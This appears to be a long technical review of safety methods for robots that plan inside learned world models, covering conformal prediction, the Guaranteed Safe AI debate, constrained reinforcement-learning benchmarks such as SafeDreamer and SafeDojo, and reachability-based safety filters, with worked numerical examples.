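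If a safety check rejects any plan with an estimated risk above 5%, a single plan chosen at random would still slip through about one time in 21. With 100 plans to choose from, at least one slips through more than 99% of the time, and the planner picks it. Searching more plans only lowers the estimated risk further. With 1,000 plans, the lowest estimate averages about 0.3%.

Real errors are rarely independent, since similar lifts tend to share the same mistake. This correlation reduces the benefit of drawing more plans at random, but it doesn't help against a planner that searches systematically, because once the planner finds a region where the model is too optimistic, it will keep searching there. A policy trained inside the model can do the same over millions of attempts. Dann and colleagues describe a model that is 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial transition, which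 the policy learns to visit repeatedly.

The bounds above hold under this kind of search only because $e$ is a worst-case error. Even then, Lobel and Parr show that the loss from optimising inside the model can be twice the error in evaluating a fixed policy, because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate that of the best one. The bounds no longer apply if a developer replaces $e$ with the average error on old recordings.

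Dann and colleagues propose to train the model against its own exploitation. Their objective is

$$\min_{\widehat{M}}\; \max_{\pi}\; \left| V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\widehat{M}) \right|$$

where $M$ is the real environment, $\widehat{M}$ the learned model and $V_\pi$ the value of following policy $\pi$. One side looks for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value, and the other adjusts the model to close that gap. They prove that the search for the worst policy amounts to an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is the model's own one-step error. On continuous control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

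This seems the right target for a safety model, with cost in place of reward. However, to correct the model where it is too optimistic about hard pulls, someone has to make the robot pull hard and record the result. That does little harm when the robot is handling sweets, but it is unacceptable when a person is in the way.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not require knowing $e$. It treats the model as a black box, measures its errors on a set of real trials, and adds a safety margin large enough to cover most of them.

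Take 99 lifts that played no part in training, called the calibration set. For each one, the engineers record the largest amount by which the sweets came closer to the bag's opening than the model had predicted. They then sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. With $n$ trials and a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, the margin is the error at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

For $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, that is the 95th smallest error. If it is 4 cm, the software assumes the sweets could be up to 4 cm closer to the opening than predicted, and rejects any lift that could then spill them.

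The guarantee is that the error on the next lift has at least a 95% probability of staying within the margin. If the new lift comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 95 of those places it is no larger than the margin. This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model or the distribution of its errors, but a bad model produces a wide margin, which makes the robot overly cautious.

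The promise holds only on average. If one bag in ten is made of stiff foil, the margin could cover every soft bag and only half of the foil ones and still reach 95% overall. Strict guarantees also need many trials. To tolerate one miss in a thousand, the engineers need at least 999 calibration lifts, because with fewer, the position given by the formula is past the end of the list.

The condition that causes the most trouble in robotics is that the new lift must come from the same source as the calibration lifts. Suppose a careful person steered the arm during calibration, but a planner now uses the 4 cm margin to choose its own lifts and favors fast ones that just pass the check. These lifts differ from the calibration lifts, and the planner selected them partly because the model's predictions for them are too optimistic, so the 95% coverage guarantee no longer applies. If the distribution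 of lifts has shifted by a total variation distance of 0.2, coverage can fall to 75%, and measuring that distance is as hard as measuring $e$.

Engineers can recalibrate the margin while the planner is in charge, but the new margin changes the planner's choices again. One response is adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the margin as errors occur during operation. The environment may also react. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a test driver stepping in. If other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, that record may no longer predict how safe the car will be. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should assume such shifts will occur.

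The bag filter uses reachability analysis, a method for computing the unsafe set. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even computing this set perfectly would give an assurance only with respect to the data behind the world model and the failure classifier. They write that the robot would try its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". If the world model was not trained on stiff foil bags, the assurance does not cover them.

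### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to make this dependence explicit and then prove as much as possible. They define guaranteed safe AI as a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The AI system can remain a black box because the verifier can check its outputs instead of its inner workings.

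They support the approach with an example from bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, they write, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Testing finds some faults, but they think it cannot show that no serious ones remain.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models range from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification must hold in all possible worlds. A trained black-box simulator, such as the model in the bag experiment, is level 1. Causal models fully audited by human experts are level 3, and models formally verified against the laws of physics are level 4. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. Ordinary testing is level 1 or 2, and strong guarantees need at least level 8.

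One of their examples is a household robot. Its specification includes cleaning rooms, fetching things and ensuring that no harm comes to humans, and its world model covers different home layouts and the robot's limits. This is fine as a statement of the goal, but much work remains, since somebody would have to define harm in a form that a verifier can use, for every home where the robot might work.

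They note that if the world model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ per step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$, the same expression as in the bound for rollouts. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 100 steps, even a flawless proof guarantees only a 37% probability of safety.

### The dispute over the world model

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. The verification tool that engineers used on the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software checked only for bugs. It did not guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer's transistors would work. Dickson also notes that self-driving cars come with no proof that they won't crash, even though such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

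Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal moves the problem, because developers now have to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that networks with even a few billion parameters are far too large for formal tools. Checking the policy's outputs instead of its weights avoids this second problem for the policy. It helps less when a robot's world model is learned, because that model is itself a large network that everyone has to trust.

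Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann mainly argues that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, it could include only the fact that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees, not the precise value. If the true behaviour always falls within the range that the model allows, a proof about the whole range also holds for the real system. Ammann calls such a model a sound over-approximation. Ammann also rejects the choice between certainty and mere estimates, since a proof can establish that a risk is at most 1%.

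This is a good answer in principle, and it works in practice for some machines. It is unclear whether a robot's model can use a range wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. If the model allows for every way the sweets might slide, any lift might spill them, and the only provably safe action is to leave the bag on the table. People make the problem much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting the model include a set of possible behaviours for each person, but a set that includes everything a toddler might do in a kitchen leaves the robot few safe actions. A commenter under Ammann's reply asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Ammann partly agrees, saying that the approach suits areas with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids, better than problems that depend on individual people's actions.

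Ammann's example from robotics is a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot trained in simulation. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model, but approximating it with three extra simulated springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. As Ammann says, this simplification has no certified error bound. The example is evidence that a rough model can be useful, which few people dispute, but it leaves open whether anyone can prove a bound on such a model's error.

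Dickson expects guarantees to hold only over short periods, but Ammann argues that short periods may be enough if a simple backup controller stands ready. The verifier then only has to show that, for the next two steps or so, the advanced controller will keep the robot in states from which the backup can recover. This makes each proof much easier, but the risk still adds up. If the model can be wrong with a probability of 1% at each step, the robot can leave the recoverable states unexpectedly at any step, and the guarantee again falls to 37% over 100 steps. With a learned model, engineers also have to estimate the set of recoverable states.

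For this reason, both the proposal and Ammann's reply include a run-time monitor, which compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to the backup when they disagree. A guarantee with stated assumptions is more useful when a monitor checks them. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of the reply therefore goes too far in saying that monitoring, though an excellent idea, would be pointless if anyone believed in the guarantee. But the comment does suggest that much of the safety in a real robot would come from the monitor and the backup.

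Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is convincing for a model that experts can read. It is much less convincing for a latent state of several hundred numbers per image patch, because an auditor can't find explicit assumptions there to dispute.

### The programme in 2026

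The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI that pursues these ideas, but the programme has moved away from robots. Dalrymple, its first director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so it no longer made sense to pay a separate team to train specialised ones. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme, and the £18 million set aside for it went to software tools for mathematical modelling and proof, according to *Safeguarded AI* (2026) by Ammann, who has since taken over as director.

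The first applications are in cybersecurity, where the system to be verified is made of symbols and Dickson's main objection is weaker. The programme plans to move on to controlling physical systems as the tools mature, and "robotics in human environments" appears in an appendix of possible uses. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on verified gatekeepers for powerful AI has become less likely, so the programme aims instead to make society more resilient.

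Better AI should make proofs much easier to produce, and it may also help experts write models and specifications. Dickson considered modelling and specification harder than proof, and that still seems right for a robot handling soft objects near people, because faster proving does not reveal how an object such as a foil bag behaves.

### LeCun's built-in costs

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes putting the safety objective inside the agent. It is a position paper that presents a vision rather than a finished design. The agent has six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts future states, a cost module scores them, and an actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for each task.

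The cost module has two parts. The first, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and computes a single number for the agent's "discomfort". For a robot, LeCun suggests including excessive external forces, dangerous heat or chemicals, and the handling of dangerous tools. The agent cannot change this part by learning, which is meant to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. The second part, a trainable critic, estimates future intrinsic cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that every module is assumed to be differentiable. The actor can therefore calculate how a small change in each movement would alter the predicted cost, and adjust its plan.

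This has an advantage over a policy that maps images straight to movements. The robot acts because it predicted a certain future and gave it a low cost, and engineers can in principle inspect both the prediction and the cost. They can also change the cost without training a new policy. But there is no verifier, and the actor is a very efficient version of the planner with 100 lifts. It acts to lower the predicted cost, whether the reduction comes from a gentler lift or from an error in the model.

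Another objection is that most of the safety problem lies in a cost function that LeCun only sketches. A force sensor can detect excessive pressure directly, but recognising that a toddler might choke on a sweet takes a trained network, which, like any other, can fail in unfamiliar situations. A gain on the task can also outweigh the safety cost unless the planner treats safety as a separate constraint.

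A hard-wired cost module that reads the latent state can also become unreliable if the world model keeps learning, because the numbers in that state can change meaning while the module stays the same. Freezing the encoder avoids this, but then it can't learn to perceive new hazards. Retraining the cost module along with the encoder gives up the fixed cost that was supposed to constrain the agent.

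By 2026, Zholus and colleagues had shown with RoboJEPA that the predictive half of the design works on real robots. RoboJEPA still lacks the safety half, because no part of the model scores how bad an outcome such as a spill would be.

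## Benchmarks of policies trained under safety limits inside a world model

RoboJEPA has no score for harm, but several other world models do, and researchers have trained policies inside them to keep that score low. This training usually reduces average harm in simulator benchmarks, though individual runs can still cause harm. Few of the benchmarks test settings that differ much from the training data.

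### A budget for harm

Nearly all of these projects start from a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a safety cost for each step and a budget $d$ for the total:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

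The policy $\pi$ should collect as much reward $r_t$ as it can while the expected total of the costs $c_t$ stays within the budget. If each lift that spills the bag of sweets has a cost of 1, a budget of 0.05 allows an average of one spill in 20 lifts.

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) points out that when each step in a harmful state has a cost of 1, a budget on the average total cost per run also limits the probability of ever reaching such a state. This limit is only informative if the budget is below 1. In Safety Gym, a family of simulated navigation tasks, the usual budget is 25 for a run of 1,000 steps. A policy that avoids all hazards in 39 runs but spends the whole of the fortieth in one has an average cost of 25, so it meets the budget.

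### Putting a price on cost

To train under a budget, most methods give cost a price, called a Lagrange multiplier and written $\lambda$. The policy maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. After each round of practice, the algorithm raises the price if the average cost $\bar{c}$ was over budget and lowers it if the cost was under budget:

$$\lambda \;\leftarrow\; \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\bar{c} - d)\big)$$

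The step size $\alpha$ controls how fast the Lagrange multiplier changes. *SafeDojo* (2026), which describes a method for training robot arms, uses a cost budget of 0.2, a step size of 0.05 and an initial multiplier of 0.2. If 16 imagined lifts have an average cost of 0.5, the multiplier rises to 0.2 + 0.05 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.215.

That is a small change. For example, a fast lift might have a reward one standard deviation above the average of the 16 and a cost two standard deviations above average. Its combined score is 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 before the update and 0.57 afterwards, so the algorithm still makes such lifts more likely. The score turns negative only when the weight on cost exceeds 0.5, which would take just over 20 updates at the same average cost.

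SafeDojo trains for only 20 to 100 updates, so the starting weight of its safety penalty strongly affects the results. On one task, the trained arm finished without touching an obstacle in 38% of attempts when the weight started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2, and 26% at 0.6.

### LAMBDA and SafeDreamer

LAMBDA (As et al.), an early method of this kind, learns from camera images. Because a single world model may be wrong, LAMBDA samples several versions that are all plausible given the data and runs the same policy in each. It uses the highest predicted reward, which encourages the policy to try promising actions, and the highest predicted safety cost, which makes the policy cautious. If five versions predict costs of 0, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.6 and the limit is 0.2, the policy fails because the highest cost exceeds the limit, even though the average is 0.14.

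LAMBDA met its cost limits on all six Safety Gym tasks in the 2022 study. The method assumes that the true behaviour of the world is among the versions its world model treats as plausible. If none of the five versions predicts a spill, the highest predicted cost is close to zero even if a spill would happen.

SafeDreamer followed in 2023. Like LAMBDA, it has a cost critic, a network that estimates the cost still to come after the last step of a rollout. Huang and colleagues use its 15-step rollouts in two ways. In the first, software plans afresh at every decision:

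1. The planner draws 500 random sequences of 15 actions, and the world model predicts what each would lead to.
2. The cost head scores every predicted step. The planner scales the average up to the length of a whole run and compares it with the limit.
3. If enough sequences pass, the planner keeps those with the highest reward. If too few pass, it keeps those with the lowest cost.
4. The planner draws new sequences similar to the ones it kept, for six rounds in all. The robot carries out only the first action, and planning starts again.

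One version of the planner also uses the cost critic and a multiplier to rank the sequences that pass.

The second way is for robots that have no time to plan. The algorithm starts imagined rollouts from recorded situations, adds the critics' estimates of the reward and cost after each rollout ends, and adjusts the policy to increase reward and reduce cost. The trained policy acts without planning ahead, but it still needs the world model to turn camera images into the latent state.

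Huang and colleagues set the cost limit at 2 because a limit of zero stopped the planner from working. Even in a safe state, the cost head may return a small positive number, so no sequence would pass a limit of zero. With a limit of 2 and a run of 1,000 steps, the predicted cost over 15 steps has to stay below 0.03, which leaves little room for error in the cost head.

On five camera-based tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, Huang and colleagues' version that trains a policy in imagination earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less safety cost. LAMBDA was at some disadvantage because they lowered its cost limit from the standard 25 to 2. Planning earned more reward than the trained policy when obstacles moved. The trained policy did better at pushing a box because it learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box, which the planner had difficulty discovering.

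In a racing game where each skid added 1 to the safety cost, a learner trained to limit that cost averaged 0.04, compared with 580 for a similar learner trained without it. Its reward was less than 2% lower. In a driving simulator, the car reached its destination in all ten tests, but had an average safety cost of 2.2 per drive from collisions or leaving the road. It was tested on the same road it was trained on.

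Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that used the simulator itself instead of a learned model. Even with this perfect model, the planner struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles. They attribute this to its 15-step horizon and the lack of a cost critic to estimate safety violations beyond that horizon.

### Low cost from standing still

Huang and colleagues mention that a robot in these tasks can always achieve zero cost by not moving. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, ran SafeDreamer on longer tasks, where it never reached the goal in a C-shaped maze or pushed an object to its target with a simulated arm. Its average costs were 13 in the maze and 6.7 with the arm, against a limit of 25. They attribute the low cost in the maze mainly to the robot staying where it was.

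Gorbov and colleagues' own method, which sets the robot a series of nearby safe subgoals, reached the goal in 88% of the maze runs and 42% of the arm runs. They had little reason to tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own, so their comparison may exaggerate the difference. But they are right that a cost figure means little without a success rate.

They report an average cost of 15.2 ± 17.3 for their method in the maze and count it as meeting the limit of 25. But some of the values in that average must have been above 25, because costs cannot be negative and the standard deviation could not otherwise be as high as 17.3.

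### SafeDojo

SafeDreamer trains small networks from scratch, whereas SafeDojo starts with OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter VLA already trained on successful demonstrations, and trains it further inside a 14-billion-parameter video world model. The aim is for a robot arm to complete tasks without hitting obstacles.

In each round of practice, the policy receives an image and an instruction and makes 16 imagined attempts. The world model takes the actions eight at a time and generates eight video frames showing the result, from which the policy continues. Two networks then score each attempt:

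- The success classifier looks at the generated frames and estimates whether the task is complete.
- The contact predictor takes the latent state before each group of eight actions, along with the actions themselves, and estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each one.

The contact predictor does not use the frames that its eight actions produce. When it also received the predicted future states, safe completion on one task rose from 48% to 50%, but overall completion fell from 60% to 58%. *SafeDojo* suggests that accumulated prediction errors made the scores noisier.

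The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. A 16-step collision in a 240-step attempt therefore gives a cost of 1. Averaging over all 240 steps would give only 0.07, well within the budget of 0.2.

However, the budget then no longer corresponds to a particular collision rate. On the task used to choose the starting price, the selected policy had a predicted cost of 0.101, about half the budget, but in the simulator the arm still touched an obstacle in 28% of attempts. According to the paper, staying within this budget does not show that the policy meets the original safety constraint.

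To update the policy, the algorithm scores each of the 16 attempts by how far its reward and cost lie from the group's averages. It then subtracts the cost score, multiplied by the penalty weight, from the reward score, and makes attempts with higher combined scores more likely. One weakness of this relative scoring is that if all 16 attempts hit the obstacle equally badly, their cost scores are all zero, and the policy learns nothing from that group about avoiding the obstacle, however large the penalty weight.

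### Results in the simulator and on real arms

SafeLIBERO, the benchmark for SafeDojo, has four suites of four tabletop tasks each, such as putting a bowl on a plate or milk in a basket. The obstacle is close to the target object at Level I, and farther away but in the arm's path at Level II. The researchers trained only on Level I.

For each suite, the world model and the contact predictor were trained on 750 recorded attempts with a collision and 750 without. A separate policy was then trained for each task, without recording any more collisions.

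A safe success is an attempt in which the arm completes the task without touching an obstacle. The table compares SafeDojo with the policy it started from and three other methods. SafeVLA trains a policy under a safety limit in the simulator, without a world model. WMPO trains a policy in a world model without a safety limit, and AEGIS filters actions while the arm runs. All figures are percentages averaged over tasks.

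| Method | Level I: no contact | Level I: safe success | Level II: no contact | Level II: safe success | Real arms: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 63.9 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 43.4 | 10 |
| SafeVLA | 71.3 | 45.0 | 75.9 | 49.5 | 36 |
| WMPO | 64.4 | 44.9 | 68.3 | 46.1 | 18 |
| AEGIS | 81.5 | 28.5 | 88.5 | 30.5 | 16 |
| SafeDojo | 72.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 | 49.6 | 70 |

On Level I, SafeDojo beats SafeVLA, the next best method, by 8.25 percentage points in safe success. This is a useful improvement, but most of it comes from completing more tasks rather than from acting more safely. The share of attempts without contact is only 1.5 points higher, and the arm still touches an obstacle in more than a quarter of attempts.

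The Level II result is weaker. SafeDojo's lead in safe success is one extra success in 800 attempts, and it touches obstacles slightly more often than SafeVLA. On one Level II task, placing two mugs on plates, safe success was 6%, compared with 14% for the starting policy. Moving the obstacle is also a modest change, since the arm, objects and kind of harm are all familiar.

SafeDojo was also tested on real Franka arms, in five tasks with an obstacle in the way and ten trials per task. It succeeded safely in 35 of 50 trials, against 18 for SafeVLA. Nine of those successes were with a bowl, nine with an apple, seven putting bread in a toaster, five stacking blocks with one arm and five stacking blocks with two. The difference is large enough to take seriously, but with so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for SafeDojo's rate runs from about 56% to 81%. Every obstacle was a box, so the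 results may not hold for other obstacles.

The researchers tested the contact predictor separately on imagined states it had not trained on. Given one step with contact and one without, it gave the higher probability to the step with contact 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the suite. It therefore ranks steps well, but this result does not give the false-safe rate, which depends on the threshold an engineer sets for rejecting an action. The contact labels are also just yes or no, so a light brush against the box counts the same as a hard blow.

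### Imagined cost is often too low

SafeDojo uses imagined attempts to set how heavily to penalize cost, as does the version of SafeDreamer that trains a policy in imagination. This works only if imagined cost is close to real cost. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, checked this for teams of agents that learn together. Their two benchmarks are a set of StarCraft battles, where the cost is the number of units lost, and a set of simulated robots whose joints several agents control, where breaking a speed limit incurs a cost. They tested no physical robots, so "real" cost here means cost in the game or simulator.

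Over 14 steps, the imagined cost was lower than the real cost in 17 of 18 training runs. With the standard update to the penalty weight, it was about a third too low in the battle examined and 35% too low for one simulated robot. The 35% figure is an average of three runs that varied widely, with shortfalls of 68%, 23% and 4%. If the penalty weight is adjusted until the imagined cost settles at a limit of 25, and the model underestimates by 35%, the real cost is about 38.

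Shmueli and Shperberg also prove where such a gap comes from:

$$J - \widehat{J} \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big( B_c(t) + \gamma\, B_V(t) \big)$$

$J$ is the real cost over $H$ steps, $\widehat{J}$ is the imagined cost, and $\gamma$ is the discount. $B_c$ is the error of the cost head, and $B_V$ is the error in predicting the next state, measured by how much it changes future cost. Both are averages over the situations the real system visits, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

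In the battle, the cost head's error was less than 1% of the real cost, so the predicted states are probably the main problem. The same could be true of the bag. The cost head might recognise spilled sweets perfectly, but if the world model predicts that the bag will stay upright, a better cost head won't help. Shmueli and Shperberg also tried to calculate a guaranteed safety margin from the errors, but it was too loose to use, like the error bounds for long rollouts.

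The paper's own system sets the penalty weight from the safety cost of real episodes rather than imagined ones. On the simulated robot, where the limit was 25, the final cost was about 17 with real episodes and 87 with imagined ones. Each rule had only three runs, and the results with imagined episodes varied widely. In the battle, the team lost 2.05 units with real episodes and 2.49 with imagined ones, a difference within the noise. Neither rule came close to the limit of zero losses.

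A penalty weight based on real cost cannot make up for a cost head that misses a hazard altogether. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a simple example in which the weight rises forever while the policy remains unsafe. The algorithm multiplies the weight by the predicted cost, so if the model predicts the same cost for a safe and an unsafe action, no weight will steer the policy towards the safe one. Too high a weight also causes problems. When it was five times the level at which cost and reward count equally, the agents in the battle learned to avoid fighting, won nothing and incurred the full cost.

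The rule based on real cost also requires developers to let the policy cause real harm and count it. That is acceptable in StarCraft and tolerable in tests with sweets, but with people nearby, developers would have to use the imagined cost or measure harm to a substitute such as a dummy.

World models reduce the real practice a policy needs. In about half of the StarCraft tests, the stronger of two methods without a world model needed at least ten to twenty times as many steps to match the cost and win rate of the system with one. Needing fewer steps can lower the total harm done during training, even if each step is no safer. On one simulated four-legged robot, the system with a world model accumulated a cost of about 23,000 over a million steps. A method without one accumulated 93,000 over ten million steps and ended with a worse policy. But over the first million steps, that method had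 almost no cost above the limit, while the system with a world model exceeded it by about 14,500.

Shmueli and Shperberg say that their results do not guarantee that any single episode stays within the limit. If even one violation is unacceptable, they advise adding a component that checks each action before the agent carries it out.

### Penalising what the model does not know

Another use of a world model in training is to keep the policy away from situations where the model lacks data. This matters most when the policy learns only from old recordings, because nobody corrects the model when the policy finds one of its errors. MOPO, a method from 2020, handles this by changing the reward:

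$$\tilde{r} = r - \kappa\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates how uncertain the model is about taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty.

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applies the idea to robots. Its world model is an ensemble of predictors, each of which predicts the next observation and how much random variation to expect. The method measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the predictors disagree, and uses it during training to stop the policy from relying on doubtful predictions.

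Suppose five predictors estimate how far a soft bag will tip under a hard pull, and they predict 19, 20, 21, 22 and 23 degrees, a variance of 2. For a stiff foil bag, they predict 5, 15, 30, 40 and 60 degrees, a variance of 370. If $\kappa$ is 0.01, subtracting $\kappa$ times the variance reduces a reward of 1 to 0.98 for the soft bag and to −2.7 for the foil bag. The policy therefore learns to avoid foil bags, or at least not to pull them hard.

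*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses five prediction heads, each trained on its own random sample of the recordings, to predict every step of a rollout, and stops the rollout once their predictions differ by more than a fixed threshold. The experiments use ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, and Ant, a simulated one. As the model improves, the predictions should stay close for longer, which allows longer rollouts. This seems more sensible than stopping every rollout after 15 steps, since a model may predict a slow lift accurately for several seconds but a hard pull for only a fraction of a second.

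With either technique, the policy still needs a safety cost. If the recordings contain many spills, for example, the predictors may agree that a hard pull will cause one, and the uncertainty penalty will be close to zero. The predictors can also all make the same mistake, since they learn from much the same recordings. LAMBDA uses the highest cost among several models, which accounts for both harm and uncertainty but does not correct errors the models share.

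### Where the examples of harm come from

A cost head needs examples of harm to learn to predict it. In all of these projects, most or all of the harm took place in a simulator or game. LAMBDA, SafeDreamer and the multi-agent system learn from the agents' own collisions and other violations during training. Gorbov and colleagues begin with 30,000 random steps, after which their cost model recognises only 20% to 30% of the hazardous states in the maze. It needs about 500,000 training steps to become competent. They also keep the numbers of safe and unsafe examples equal, because a network trained on few unsafe examples can score well by never predicting harm.

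All of SafeDojo's collision data comes from 3,000 recordings in the SafeLIBERO simulator, across the four suites. SafeVLA went through 4,282 unsafe attempts while training on a single suite, nearly six times as many as SafeDojo used for that suite. SafeDojo was adapted to the real arms with 50 recorded demonstrations per task, none with a collision, so its contact predictor was never trained on a real collision. The results with the box suggest that its simulator training carried over, at least for a rigid object that the simulator can model well.

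The world model can then generate more examples from these. According to As and colleagues, their policy learns from unsafe events that the model generates, so the robot does not have to experience each one in reality. A policy can train on thousands of imagined collisions generated from 750 recorded ones, with the arm at different angles and speeds.

However, varying a recorded collision does not add a new kind of hazard, such as a child reaching into the arm's path. Developers could simulate such an event and add it to the training data, but only if they thought of it and the simulator represented the child's movements well enough. None of these benchmarks tests whether a policy trained on generated hazards can avoid a kind of harm missing from the original data.

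## Robot trials of filters that override unsafe actions

A policy that meets its safety limit on average can still cause harm on any single attempt, so some researchers add a filter that overrides unsafe actions at run time. The same filter can override the actions of a trained policy or of a person steering the robot by hand. Nakamura and colleagues built their filter for the bag of sweets using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for finding the states from which harm is unavoidable. Most later filters use the same method.

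### Finding the point of no return

The method starts with a margin function $\ell(s)$, which is negative when the state $s$ is in the failure set. For collisions, the margin can simply be the distance to the obstacle. From this the method computes a safety value $V(s)$, the lowest margin the robot will ever reach from $s$ if it does its best to stay safe. A negative value means that the robot will end up in the failure set whatever it does, so the states with negative values make up the unsafe set. The value satisfies

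$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$. In words, the worst margin from now on is either the margin now or the worst margin after the best available action, whichever is lower.

Suppose a cart rolls along a row of squares towards a line it must not cross. Its state is the number of squares left before the line and its speed in squares per step. At each step the cart can speed up by one, slow down by one or keep its speed, up to a maximum of 3, and it then moves that many squares. The margin is the number of squares left, so it is 0 at the line and −1 one square past it.

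With two squares left and a speed of 3, the margin is 2 and nothing has gone wrong yet. The best the cart can do is brake to speed 2, which takes it right up to the line. Braking again to speed 1 carries it one square over, and then it stops. The value of the starting state is therefore min{2, −1} = −1. With three squares left, the same braking ends exactly at the line and the value is 0. Doing this for every state gives the following values:

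| Squares left | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 |

Four of these states have a negative value, although the cart has not crossed the line in any of them.

The calculation also produces a safety policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}$, which always takes the action that leads to the highest value. For the cart, that means braking. The filter then follows one rule:

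$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } V\big(f(s, a_{\text{task}})\big) > \varepsilon \\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a_{\text{task}}$ is the action that the task policy proposes, and $\varepsilon$ is a small buffer for errors. If $\varepsilon = 0$ and a cart is moving at speed 2 with four squares left, the filter blocks speeding up, which would lead to a value of −2, but allows the cart to keep its speed, which leads to a value of 1. At the next step, keeping the same speed would lead to −1, so the safety policy takes over and brakes. Engineers call this kind of filter least restrictive because it overrides the task policy only at the last moment.

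### From a table to camera images

The cart's table has 20 entries, but such tables grow exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. Ten quantities with ten possible values each already need ten billion entries, and the latent state of the bag has nearly 100,000 numbers. Nakamura and colleagues therefore approximate the value with a neural network, in four steps:

1. They record the robot's camera images and actions and train a world model on them.
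2. A person marks the images that show a failure. A classifier trained on these labels takes the place of the margin function.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm practises inside the world model. One network learns to estimate the safety value, and another, the safety policy, learns actions that raise it. Each imagined rollout starts from a recorded image, because a latent state chosen at random may not correspond to any real situation.
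4. During operation, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action, and the filter applies the rule above.

Nobody has to demonstrate how to recover from a near-spill, and the robot does not have to practise near-spills in reality.

The equation changes slightly for this purpose:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

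The discount $\gamma$, set to 0.9999, makes repeated updates settle on a single answer. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible next states $z'$ when the world model predicts more than one. This average can be high even when an action is sometimes dangerous. If an action leads to a value of 0.9 with 90% probability and −0.9 with 10% probability, the average is 0.72, which would pass the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 used for the manipulation tasks. Nakamura and colleagues mention that one could use the worst of several samples instead. The bag task does not have this problem because its world model predicts only one next state.

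### A simulated car and three blocks

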